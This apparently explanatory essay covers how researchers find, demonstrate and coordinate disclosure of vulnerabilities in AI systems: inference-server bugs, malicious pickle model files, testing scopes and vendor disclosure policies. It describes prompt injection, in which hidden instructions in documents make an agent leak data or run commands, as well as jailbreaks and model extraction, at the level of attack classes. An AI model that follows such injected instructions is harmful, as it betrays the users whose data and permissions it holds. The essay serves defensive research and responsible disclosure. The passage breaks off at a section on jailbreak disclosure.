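# The Responsibilities of Security Researchers Who Find and Demonstrate Vulnerabilities in AI Systems

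## What does an AI vulnerability researcher do?

An AI vulnerability researcher looks for weaknesses in AI systems that an attacker could use, demonstrates that they are real, and helps the people responsible for the system fix them. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone violate a system's security by reading what should be private (confidentiality), altering what should stay intact (integrity), or stopping the system from working (availability). "Flaw" is a broader term for any condition that lets a system break a safety or security policy, so a chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions has a flaw even if nobody's data is at risk.

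Researchers have hunted for vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers for decades, and AI vulnerability researchers have adopted most of their procedures. They still have to learn the many parts of an AI system, because who can fix a vulnerability depends on which part is at fault.

### The layers of an AI system

A chatbot or coding assistant has layers that different people write and maintain. The central layer is the model, a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the output becomes useful. Flaws in models behave differently from flaws in ordinary software, partly because no programmer writes the weights by hand. A researcher studying the model might look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make it produce what its safeguards should block.

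Developers save a trained model to a file so that it can be loaded and run on another machine. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) explains that many AI frameworks save models with pickle, a Python module, and that an attacker can craft a pickle file that runs code of the attacker's choosing when someone loads it. Later formats such as TensorFlow's SavedModel reduce this danger by separating the model's description from its execution.

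An inference server, such as vLLM, SGLang or Ollama, is the program that loads the model file and answers users' requests. Chips are expensive, so the server handles many people's requests together and keeps intermediate results for reuse. Only its bookkeeping separates one customer's text from another's, which makes the server a security boundary. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 potential vulnerabilities found by sending vLLM and SGLang overlapping streams of valid requests. The developers had confirmed 10 of them. In one case, a request picked up stale stored results from another, and the victim's answer contained a wrong value from somebody else's prompt. The bug was in the server, not the model, and it produced no error message.

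The server runs on hardware, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which is controlled by built-in software called firmware. The chip maker NVIDIA recruits an *Offensive Hardware Security Researcher* to study chip designs and an *Offensive Security Researcher* to look for vulnerabilities in firmware and critical system software.

The application is the top layer, the part that a user sees. It may search a company's documents or connect the model to tools such as email, a browser or a command line. A model with tools is called an agent, and it can take actions as well as answer questions. Agents are exposed to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or developer.

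Most of the vulnerabilities on public record are in the software around the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, sorted 529 reported vulnerabilities from 77 open-source projects. Applications accounted for 50.3% of them, and the software for training, managing and running models for another 42.7%. Traditional faults, such as missing access controls, made up 81.5% of the total. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of 295 security advisories, found a pattern much like that of conventional software. Both studies cover open-source packages, so they reveal little about the weights of commercial models that outsiders cannot download. Also, 348 of Wang and colleagues' 529 cases came from huntr, a platform that pays for reports, so the proportions partly reflect where bounty hunters chose to look.

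The layers also matter for repair. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that fixes often belong to different teams (data engineers, model trainers, application developers and others), and that many failures cross from one layer into the next. In prompt injection, for example, hidden text enters through the application, the model follows it as an instruction, and a tool carries it out with the user's permissions. Three teams could each plausibly refer the researcher to the other two.

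### The basic terms, and where coordinated disclosure came from

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. Sometimes the only effect is to show that the vulnerability exists, and a demonstration of that kind, usually code or a recorded test, is called a proof of concept. Whether a file is considered a proof of concept or an exploit depends a good deal on who holds it and how far its author developed it.

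A patch is an update that removes a vulnerability. The vendor, who makes or maintains the product, writes the patch, and the deployer, who runs a copy of the product, has to install it. A CVE identifier is the public catalog number of a recognized vulnerability. Vendors, deployers and researchers use it to make sure they are discussing the same one.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a vulnerability first to those who can fix it, and to the public after a fix or an agreed period. The practice goes back to 1988, when the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program, led to the founding of what is now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC has passed reports between researchers and vendors ever since. In their CERT/CC guide, Householder and colleagues place coordinated disclosure between telling everyone everything at once and never telling anyone.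 Immediate publication exposes users to attack before they have a fix, while silence leaves them unaware of a danger that an attacker may discover independently.

The practice used to be called "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC dropped that name because vendors called researchers irresponsible for publishing before a patch existed, while researchers called vendors irresponsible for taking too long to write one.

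### One case, from scope to publication

The work has six stages: agreeing on the scope, finding a vulnerability, demonstrating it, reporting it, fixing it, and publishing the findings. In a hypothetical case, an independent researcher examines a small open-source library that loads model files. Four volunteers maintain the library, and two inference servers include it in their code.

She begins with the scope, which is the systems she has permission to test, the methods she may use and the data she may touch. For a company's online service, the company's disclosure policy would set these limits. Here she can download the library, so she decides to test only her own copy, on her own machine, with files she has made. She does not test the public services in which several companies run the library, although a result against one of them would impress people more.

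Then she reads the code. A model file opens with a header that gives the sizes of the tables after it. The library reserves memory according to one figure in the header and copies data according to another, without checking that they match. If they differ, the library can write past the end of the reserved memory. This is memory corruption, which Wang and colleagues count among the severe risks in this kind of software.

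So far she only suspects that the bug is a security vulnerability. The crash might be just a nuisance, so her demonstration has to establish whether an attacker could use a malicious file to influence what the library overwrites. She shows that this is possible on a machine with no network connection, using a harmless marker value, and stops there. A tool that took over the whole computer would give the maintainers little more help with the repair, and it would be dangerous if it leaked. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the US National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, also recommends that vendors limit exploitation to the minimum needed to confirm a vulnerability.

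She reports through the project's private channel. Her report contains a minimized proof of concept, a written explanation and an assessment of the impact, as CISA says an ideal report should, and it also lists the affected versions. The developers of the two inference servers will need the patch too, but she has no contacts there, so she asks CERT/CC to help. Householder and colleagues list the involvement of several parties as a standard reason to bring in a coordinator, along with inexperience and disputes.

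The maintainers reproduce the crash and write a patch in private. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to set up a place for private patch development in advance, along with a list of the parties who may learn of the problem early. The maintainers send her the patch, and she finds that it corrects one kind of table but leaves the same mistake in a second kind. CISA recommends both letting the researcher check the fix and searching for other instances of the same class of vulnerability.

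On the agreed day the maintainers release a new version and an advisory with a CVE identifier, the server developers ship their updates, and she publishes her account. Deployers still have to install the updates, and many will be slow. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 publicly reachable services of this general kind and found that 45.6% had at least one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely.

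Householder and colleagues divide the process differently, into discovery, reporting, validation and triage, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Their list covers the work of everyone who handles a report. The researcher's own work starts earlier, when she works out what she is allowed to test, and she does not control much of the deployment.

### Who does the work, and for whom

If she had worked for one of the server companies or for a government, the technical work would have been nearly the same, but the permission, money and accountability would have differed.

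| Researcher | Who authorizes the testing | Who pays | To whom the researcher answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The vendor, through its disclosure policy, or an open-source license | Bounty programs, or nobody | The vendor's terms and the law |
| Academic | As above, within the university's rules | The university and research funders | The university, funders and peer reviewers |
| Commercial research firm | Clients by contract; vendors' policies for other products | Clients | The firm and its clients |
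| In-house team | The company | The company | The company |
| Government institute | Often the developer, by agreement | The public | Officials and government sponsors |

Researchers are motivated by money, curiosity, reputation, politics and a wish to protect people. In a survey that Householder and colleagues cite, only 15% of researchers expected a bounty for their disclosure. Commercial firms have a simpler motive. The security company watchTowr, whose opening for an *AI Vulnerability Research Engineer* is typical, uses the research in a product that protects paying clients.

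OpenAI's job posting for an *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* gives a fair idea of the daily work. The engineer attacks the company's own agents, such as Codex and Operator, to find vulnerabilities in the interactions between applications, infrastructure, tools and models, and confirms that an attacker could exploit them. The engineer then writes up each finding with steps to reproduce it, an assessment of its impact and advice on how to fix it. The job also includes working with the engineering teams until the vulnerability is fixed, and checking the fix.

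Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, test systems built by others. AISI's job posting *Misuse Red Team* (deadline September 30, 2026) is for a red team, a group that tests a system by attacking it with its owner's consent. The team develops attacks on the safeguards of frontier models, including some that have not yet been released. It shares its findings with British officials, other governments and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its members are subject to the Civil Service Code.

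Companies provide the access behind this work voluntarily. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which an outsider would rarely see. The institute therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines, unlike an independent researcher working with a downloaded library.

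The Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent organization, is also hiring. The role in its *Associate AI Security Researcher* (2026) posting combines finding vulnerabilities in AI systems with research on how people disclose them. The US government funds the institute, and the researcher presents findings to sponsors in the Department of War, to other decision makers and at academic conferences.

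### The duties that recur

No single code of ethics covers all these people. Householder and colleagues wrote in 2017 that coordinated disclosure had no generally accepted ethical guidelines, and they borrowed from the codes of computing societies and journalists. Still, four duties come up at every stage, whoever the employer is.

Researchers have a duty to stay within their authorization throughout a project. An in-house tester may attack the company's agent, but the company cannot authorize attacks on an outside website that the agent visits. Similarly, a researcher who learns during a coordinated disclosure that other vendors' products are unpatched does not gain permission to test them.

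To avoid harm, researchers first choose a safe place to test. Zhao and colleagues found a vulnerability that let one user's requests stall everyone else's, so testing it on a live service would have cut off other users. They tested on servers they controlled, using a small open model. CISA suggests that vendors prohibit denial-of-service attacks and the copying, changing or deleting of data. Harm is harder to judge later, when researchers decide what to disclose, because withholding information can also hurt people. CERT/CC's *Principles of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the aim as a balance in which defenders gain the ability to act without attackers gaining as much.

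Accuracy matters because an exaggerated finding takes maintainers' time away from real ones, and an understated one may wait in the queue while users remain exposed. For one security research position, NVIDIA wants someone who will confirm that reports are "real and reachable rather than noise" and who stays skeptical about the output of AI tools. A flaw in the code is reachable if an attacker's input can get to it. Until researchers have checked this, they do not know whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

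The last duty is to help fix the vulnerability. An in-house engineer can work with the developers to change the code. An outsider usually can't, but she can answer questions, test the patch and tell the maintainers when it misses a case.

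## How does a flaw in a model differ from a flaw in ordinary software?

A researcher who finds a memory error in a model-loading library can point to the faulty line of code, and the maintainers can rewrite it. She usually can't trace a flaw in the model itself to a specific line. People who work on AI security disagree about how much this difference matters.

### Two positions

Suppose a company runs an assistant that looks up customer records, and an attacker uses it to get another customer's address. The attacker may have used SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack in which the application puts the attacker's text directly into a database query and the database runs part of it as a command. Or the attacker may have used prompt injection, and the model printed the address because it followed instructions in a document.

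On one view, the company should treat both reports alike, because data leaked in both cases and the customer is no better off in one than in the other. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) starts from CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which supports this view. The definition covers any conditions or behaviors that allow the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The causes can include design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as well as software defects, so a vulnerability does not have to come from a programmer's mistake.

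Others hold that AI vulnerabilities differ in kind from ordinary software flaws because they exploit rules that a model learned from data. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data in separate channels. A model receives the user's request and any accompanying document as one stream of text, and its training determines which parts it acts on. In *Position*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) say that adapting existing processes to AI security reporting is "doomed to fail".

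The argument predates the current chatbots. In a 2021 working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto listed several dangers together: inputs altered to deceive a model, poisoned training data, copying of the model, and traditional software flaws. They wanted to apply existing vulnerability disclosure policies to AI and to have US federal cybersecurity policy address the vulnerabilities unique to AI. They complained that too many organizations adopting AI were oblivious to its vulnerabilities.

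The leaked address seems reason enough to tell the company, whether the flaw is in a model or in ordinary software. But the type of system does matter for how the researcher proves the leak and who else needs to hear about it.

### Behavior that varies between runs

A conventional program usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input. A language model computes probabilities for what comes next, and the software around it typically picks among the likely options at random, so the same attack may work once and fail a minute later. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission to the US government from the think tank Center for a New American Security, lists this variability among the structural differences between agents and traditional software.

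An attack that rarely succeeds on a single try can still be likely to succeed at least once over many tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, then k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per try, a hundred tries give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
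|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, which may not hold for real attacks. If an attack always works on one document in a hundred and never on the others, its average success rate is 1%, but repeating it on a document where it fails won't help. An attacker who learns from each failure, on the other hand, will do better than the table shows.

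A series of failed attacks may not show that a vendor has fixed a flaw in a model. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time, the vendor changes the model, and a researcher then tries the attack 100 times without success. If the rate were still 1%, she would see that result about 37% of the time. She would need 299 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success, and almost 3,000 if the rate were 0.1%.

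To report a flaw in a model accurately, a researcher should say how many times she tried the attack, how many times it worked, and under what settings, including the tries that make the finding look weaker. A striking screenshot could show the only success in a thousand tries. She also has to run more tests than she would for ordinary software, and each one could do harm if she runs it in the wrong place.

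Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, add that users and vendors already expect models to make mistakes. In their example, a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for new training data. But a repeatable way to get mail past the filter is worth reporting. For a few behaviors, though, the developer may consider a single occurrence unacceptable, and then one verified case is enough to report.

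Cattell and colleagues also note that people who use a model through an online service often cannot see which version they are using, and that after the vendor makes a change, nobody outside can reproduce the original problem. The researcher should record the date, any version label and the complete outputs while she can. This difficulty comes from how companies deliver the product, and it would arise with an online spreadsheet too.

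Ordinary software can also fail by chance. Programmers have long dealt with bugs that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. The difference is that they can often trace such a bug, force that order and make the failure happen every time.

### No line of code to name

A researcher might trace an error in a software library to one missing check. But a model's behavior is spread across billions of weights, and Hayum and colleagues note that nobody can directly inspect the chain of cause and effect behind it. Even after retraining the model, developers find it hard to confirm that the vulnerability is gone or that the fix works in other contexts.

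She can instead describe to the vendor the conditions under which the attack works. To narrow the problem, she can test whether it still works when she rewords the instruction, moves it to another part of the document, or takes away one of the agent's tools. She should keep observations, such as "the model followed instructions in the footer in 40 of 200 runs", separate from guesses about the cause, such as "the model cannot distinguish footers from commands".

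Demonstrations also matter more when a flaw has no identifiable cause. In *Securing AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) observed that defenders can often confirm a software vulnerability without exploiting it, and that this seemed less true of machine learning. They recommended a greater effort to include working exploits in disclosures. They also recommended telling users about mitigations, in addition to notifying vendors, because they expected patches to be slow and partial.

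Their brief also described exploits against machine learning as brittle, with high failure rates, and more useful as warnings than as practical threats. That judgment is now dated, because a high failure rate protects people much less when an attacker can try again and again against an agent.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues the opposite, that a fixable cause usually exists but people look for it in the wrong place. It compares a model to the database in an SQL injection. The database works as designed, and the vulnerability is in the application that exposed it to unchecked queries. Similarly, NVIDIA argues, a model that leaks training data or can be jailbroken is functioning normally, and the application around it has failed to control access or detect the attack. NVIDIA makes one exception, for weights that somebody deliberately poisoned during training.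 Poisoned weights are a specific, traceable object, and a CVE identifier might help people find them.

This is good advice about where to look first. If an agent can send a customer's address to a stranger without anyone's approval, the application's developers can change that whatever the model does. But the comparison with a database is weaker than it looks, because a developer can write a query that the database will interpret in exactly one way, and nobody can yet write a prompt with that guarantee. The application developer also can't retrain a commercial model. NVIDIA's argument is about who should get a CVE identifier, so it isn't a reason to keep a finding from the model's developer. When a finding involves more than one layer, the researcher should describe each layer's role and report to whoever can change that layer.

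### No clear exploited state

When a software library writes past the end of its memory, a researcher's harmless marker value appears where it should not, and anyone can inspect it. Cattell and colleagues observe that models lack such distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A model that gives a forbidden answer does the same sort of calculation as one that refuses, and its weights are the same afterwards.

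The researcher therefore has to decide what counts as success, preferably before she starts. Otherwise she may end up reading hundreds of outputs and counting whichever ones look bad. She also needs to run the same test without the attack, because models fail even when no one attacks them. Suppose an assistant reveals a private note in 12 of 200 runs when a document contains her hidden instruction, and in 9 of 200 runs when the instruction is removed. The leak still deserves a report, but she has not shown that her instruction causes it.

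Agents can make this easier because researchers can check whether an email was sent or a file changed. Where possible, it makes sense to measure such effects on the surrounding system instead of judging the model's words. That won't catch everything. Hayum and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may produce subtly wrong outputs that are hard to tell from legitimate ones, such as a summary that leaves out one unfavorable paragraph.

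### One flaw, many vendors

The hypothetical library had two known users, and the developers could look up others in lists of software dependencies. A flaw in a model may extend to products that share no code. Bieringer and colleagues describe the weaknesses that researchers have identified in AI as generally independent of any particular model. Altering the input to change the output, for instance, may work against any model that takes inputs. This describes types of attack, so it doesn't mean that specific text that works on one company's model will work on another's, and the researcher shouldn't claim that it will without evidence.

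Flaws in machine learning models are hard to classify in vulnerability catalogs. In a thought experiment, Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if these flaws received CVE identifiers, which are meant for vulnerabilities in products and protocols. A separate catalog covers general categories of weakness. A flaw in a learning algorithm looks more like one of those categories, while a flaw in one trained model looks more like a product vulnerability. NVIDIA similarly considers whether an issue is unique enough to one model that an identifier would help anyone fix it, and nearly always concludes that it is not.

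Lohn and Hoffman pointed out that developers often tailor a system to each user, so a vulnerability may exist in one person's version but not in another's, even when both started from the same base model.

If a flaw might also affect other vendors' models, the researcher has more people to notify. Publishing an attack once the first vendor has responded could expose the customers of vendors who have not been told about it. She can tell those vendors, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC, what she observed and why it might apply elsewhere, and let the vendors test their own models.

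### Intended behavior that nobody wrote down

People disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss poisons with a novelist, or whether an assistant should follow instructions in a calendar invitation, whereas nobody argues that a library should overwrite memory at random. The vendor may never have written down the model's intended behavior, so the policy that a researcher says the model violates may be implicit.

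Whether a model's behavior counts as a flaw, and how serious it is, depends heavily on what the model is for and what it can access. Cattell and colleagues cite a Microsoft bounty program that excluded prompt injection unless it reached other users' privileged information. Prompt injection may matter little in a basic chatbot, but it matters a lot in a system with access to someone's email. They also contrast Meta's Llama 2, which came with extensive documentation, with a Mistral model meant as a base for other developers to build on. Behavior that counts as a flaw in a finished product may be expected in a base model.

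Large sets of rules also lead to disputes. Cattell and colleagues cite Facebook's moderation system, where an outsider can collect damning cases that turn out to be understandable mistakes, and the company can dismiss a valid complaint with statistics that outsiders can't check.

The researcher should say which commitment the behavior breaks and where the vendor made it. She can start by looking in the vendor's disclosure policy. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) analyzed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. If the vendor made no such commitment, she should say that she is relying on an implicit policy and explain why a reasonable user would assume it. She should not call a design choice a security vulnerability just because she dislikes it.

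### Where the difference vanishes

None of this applies to a memory error in an inference server. A malformed request makes the server write to the wrong part of memory, a programmer finds the faulty line and corrects it, and a test confirms the repair. The same error could occur in a program that serves photographs. Cattell and colleagues list catalog entries for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, three widely used packages, as ordinary infrastructure reports. Most of the cases that Wang and colleagues counted were also traditional faults.

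Some vulnerabilities that involve a model are familiar software flaws. For example, an application may run a model's output as a command without checking it. Cisco reports that the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard catalog of weakness types, now has an example of this under command injection, and AI-related cases under SQL injection, path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) and code injection. The editors could put these under existing headings because in each case a program trusted text that it should have checked.

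A researcher can often separate a flaw in the application from the model's behavior by taking the model out. If she feeds the application a fixed piece of text in place of the model's output and the command still runs, she has found an ordinary vulnerability that she can reproduce every time. She needs repeated trials only to measure how easily an attacker can get the model to produce that text.

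### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues think "vulnerability" is too narrow a term for AI. A hiring model biased against a group its auditor never examined may do serious harm without anyone violating its security. They propose a wider term, "flaw", for unexpected model behavior outside the intent and scope its makers defined. Intent is what the model is for, and scope includes its limits and known problems the vendor doesn't expect to fix soon.

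The proposed process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, starts from a model card, a document that describes a model and its intended uses. Vendors would extend the card to cover the whole system and, where possible, state measurable targets, such as a false positive rate of 0.001 for a malware detector. A researcher could check whether the detector meets that target, whereas people could disagree about what would violate a claim like "our detector is accurate."

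The researcher would submit a set of inputs and outputs and explain how they contradict the card. The vendor would check that the samples support the report, then decide whether the behavior is in scope and violates the stated intent. It could reject the report on statistical grounds, for example because she had picked unrepresentative samples. She could then appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the vendor's confidential data without sharing it with her. Accepted samples would go into automatic tests, so that the vendor would notice if the problem returned in a later version.

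The appeal is probably the most useful part for an outsider, because the vendor may hold the only data that could settle a statistical claim about a private model. If she had found a memory error instead, she could publish her proof after the agreed period and let other engineers judge it.

The weakness of this definition is that vendors write their own model cards, so a company that promises very little will have very few flaws. Cattell and colleagues concede that Mistral's sparse card would not support the process. As a partial remedy, they propose a "common use" clause that brings a use the vendor never intended into scope once enough people adopt it, though someone would still have to decide how many people are enough.

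The process was untested when Cattell and colleagues proposed it. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, one of them calls it the minimum set of changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning, and says that a public red-teaming event would test parts of it. The proposal therefore has a new name but keeps much of the old practice. In Cattell and colleagues' example of cooperation, researchers who had extracted training data from ChatGPT followed convention by reporting the flaw privately to OpenAI and waiting 90 days before publishing.

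### The case for continuity

CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of difficulties with internet-connected devices, which the center studied in 2014 and 2015. Those devices were opaque and hard to update, and their makers were often unprepared for vulnerability reports. CERT/CC later recognized many of the same difficulties in AI and other systems, and it now regards them as general challenges that affect different systems in different ways. It concedes, however, that it isn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability in AI might mean.

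Experience with AI reports has strengthened this view at the Software Engineering Institute, where a dedicated AI incident response team started work in 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team's leaders said in 2024 that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities" and that mature cybersecurity processes should evolve to support AI. They also said that AI systems differ from traditional IT in several ways, and that the systems' complexity makes triage harder. Their evidence has its own bias, because the team grew out of a software vulnerability center and concentrates on systems used in defense and national security, so it may see more software faults than a team that mainly studies chatbots.

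CSET's *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a 2023 report by Musser, Lohn and colleagues, also concludes that organizations can extend existing cybersecurity processes to AI vulnerabilities, and that many of the challenges are social, not technical. Spring and colleagues describe one such challenge. Academic researchers knew about flaws in learning algorithms but had no clear line of communication to the people running systems that depended on them. Publishing a paper about an attack does not solve this problem if the researcher tells nobody who operates the affected systems.

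Bieringer and colleagues' stronger argument for distinguishing AI flaws from software flaws concerns secrecy. Engineers can usually share and inspect the vulnerable piece of software, but companies keep models and training data confidential, so other people may be unable to verify a report. Yet one of the researchers' main proposals is an independent third party to oversee AI security reporting and guide those affected, which is fairly close to what CERT/CC already does for software.

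By July 2026 the two approaches had begun to overlap. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws that can pass them to the platform CERT/CC uses for software vulnerabilities. Specialists from CERT/CC and the AI incident response team review each report they receive and arrange disclosure with the affected developers and vendors if the report warrants it.

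## What may a researcher test?

The owner of a system decides who may test it. A researcher seldom needs permission to test open-source software on her own computer, but she needs a company's permission to test its online assistant and has to know what that permission covers before she sends her first request.

Permission to test may come from a public disclosure policy, such as the one Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has for its own websites. It lists the web addresses covered, links to a reporting form and offers no payment. That may be enough for a website, but an AI agent can send email, spend money and fetch pages from other people's servers, so its testers need more detailed rules.

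### A sample scope

Besides the systems, methods and data, a scope should settle which accounts the researcher may use, how many requests she may send, when she must stop, and whom she can contact. Suppose a company sells an agent that reads customers' email and calendars and sends replies for them. It might offer an outside researcher these terms:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Assets | The email agent on our test site, with its mail and calendar connections. Our live site and other companies' services are out of scope. |
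| Accounts | Test accounts A and B, which we supply. |
| Methods | Hidden instructions in messages, invitations and attachments that you send to A or B. No flooding, no malware, no deceiving our staff. |
| Data | The invented records in A and B. If you see anyone's real data, do not copy it. |
| Volume | 3,000 agent runs in total, at most 300 a day. |
| Stopping | Stop and call us if real data appears, if the agent acts on anything outside A and B, or if the test site slows down. |
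| Contact | A named security engineer, by phone during tests and by encrypted email for findings. |

The company limits the assets to a test site so that a mistake doesn't affect a customer. It excludes other companies' services, even if the agent follows a link to one, because it cannot give permission to test them. The model inside the agent may also belong to somebody else. Piao and colleagues point out that many AI applications rely on models their vendors do not control. The researcher should therefore ask whether the model developer's terms also allow the test.

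The researcher gets two accounts because one of the worst things an email agent could do is pass one customer's messages to another. With only one account, she would have to involve a stranger to test for that. The records are invented so that she can prove a leak, such as an invoice from account B turning up in account A, without reading anybody's mail.

A policy's list of methods has to be specific. One policy that Piao and colleagues quote prohibits "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which a cautious lawyer could read as a ban on every prompt injection. A researcher who encounters a rule like this should ask what it means and keep a written record of the answer.

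The limit on volume protects the company's servers and budget, but it also restricts what she can find. If she spends all 3,000 runs on one attack, she will probably see it succeed even if it works only once in a thousand tries. If she divides them equally among ten attacks, each gets 300 runs. That is usually enough to see an attack that works 1% of the time, but her chance of seeing one that works once in a thousand tries falls to about 26%. A company that allows only 50 runs should not conclude much if she finds nothing.

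It helps to agree on the stopping conditions beforehand, because a researcher midway through a promising test will be tempted to try one more step. An agent may go outside the agreed scope without her intending it, so the company should block outgoing mail to every address except A and B rather than rely on her to notice. She also needs a contact who answers the phone during tests, partly so that the company's defenders don't mistake her for an attacker.

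Public policies often leave out some of these items. Piao and colleagues found that only 49% of the policies that didn't mention AI had a section on which systems were in scope, and 51% had one on prohibited actions. Among the policies that did mention AI, the figures were 88% and 60%.

### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues took their 264 companies from nine AI-related product lists that the market research firm Gartner publishes. They looked for each company's policy in security.txt, a standard file that lists a website's security contact, and then on bounty platforms, in search engines and on the company's own site. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran bounty programs, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address or something similar.

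Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labeled each by topic. To check the labels, two of them independently labeled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also compared archived versions of the policies up to August 2025 and found that 70% of the AI-related mentions dated from 2023 and 2024. Because the policies have changed so quickly, they may already differ from the versions in the study.

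The researchers then counted how often the policies put each type of AI problem in or out of scope:

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to deceive a model) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
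| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one mention in seven is 14%.

The 36% and the 18% are shares of all 264 vendors, whereas each percentage in the table is a share of the few policy statements that mention that type of problem. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks is three mentions out of eleven, and three vendors are about 1% of the sample. At most ten vendors, or about 4%, explicitly accept prompt injection. The counts are so small that if one more vendor accepted jailbreaks, the share would rise from 27% to 33%.

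When a policy described a problem by the security breach it would cause, such as access to another customer's data, the vendor nearly always accepted it (29 of 32 mentions). Vendors were much less likely to accept problems described by a technique, like jailbreaking, or by bad output. A researcher whose prompt injection makes an agent forward a stranger's invoice should therefore begin her report with the leaked invoice. Rewording won't help if the attack affects only her, because vendors commonly exclude such problems. Eight vendors excluded problems with no demonstrable impact, seven excluded expected model behavior, and five excluded problems that nobody could reproduce reliably.

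An exclusion can also be ambiguous. Tripadvisor's policy states that "attacks against our artificial intelligence systems are ineligible". That rules out a reward, but it doesn't settle whether a researcher may still test the systems and report the results unpaid. The safer reading is that Tripadvisor has not given permission, so a researcher who wants to go ahead should ask first.

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles:

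- "Proactive" vendors (46) explain how they handle AI reports. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and offer guidance. Another 29 add AI to their ordinary rules, and eight, including OpenAI, send AI issues to a separate channel that doesn't pay.
- "Silent" vendors (115) accept vulnerability reports but have not updated their policies for AI.
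- "Restrictive" vendors (103) either refuse AI reports or have no channel for any report.

The last label is a little unfair, since only seven of the 103 refuse AI reports outright and the other 96 have not published a channel. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention them, yet the company had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. A researcher could reasonably report a similar flaw there, though she couldn't be sure how the company would treat it.

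The study also compared the policies with reported AI incidents and academic research. The researchers took 320 incidents involving 47 of the vendors (319 in the results section) from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The academic papers came from four security conferences and numbered 260 according to the study's abstract, but 359 according to its description of the method. Like the policies, they mostly dealt with technical attacks. Academics were well ahead of vendors on some of these attacks. They published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to put extraction in scope in 2023.

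The incident database is not enough to conclude that vendors have the wrong priorities, because it depends on news reports and public submissions, and journalists notice a racist chatbot sooner than a leak that the vendor quietly fixed. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They recommend separate channels for reporting and tracking toxic or false output, rather than asking vendors to treat it as a vulnerability.

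### The argument over jailbreaks

The disagreement is sharpest over jailbreaks, where the developers of the most capable models still differ. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared these developers' rules in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers.

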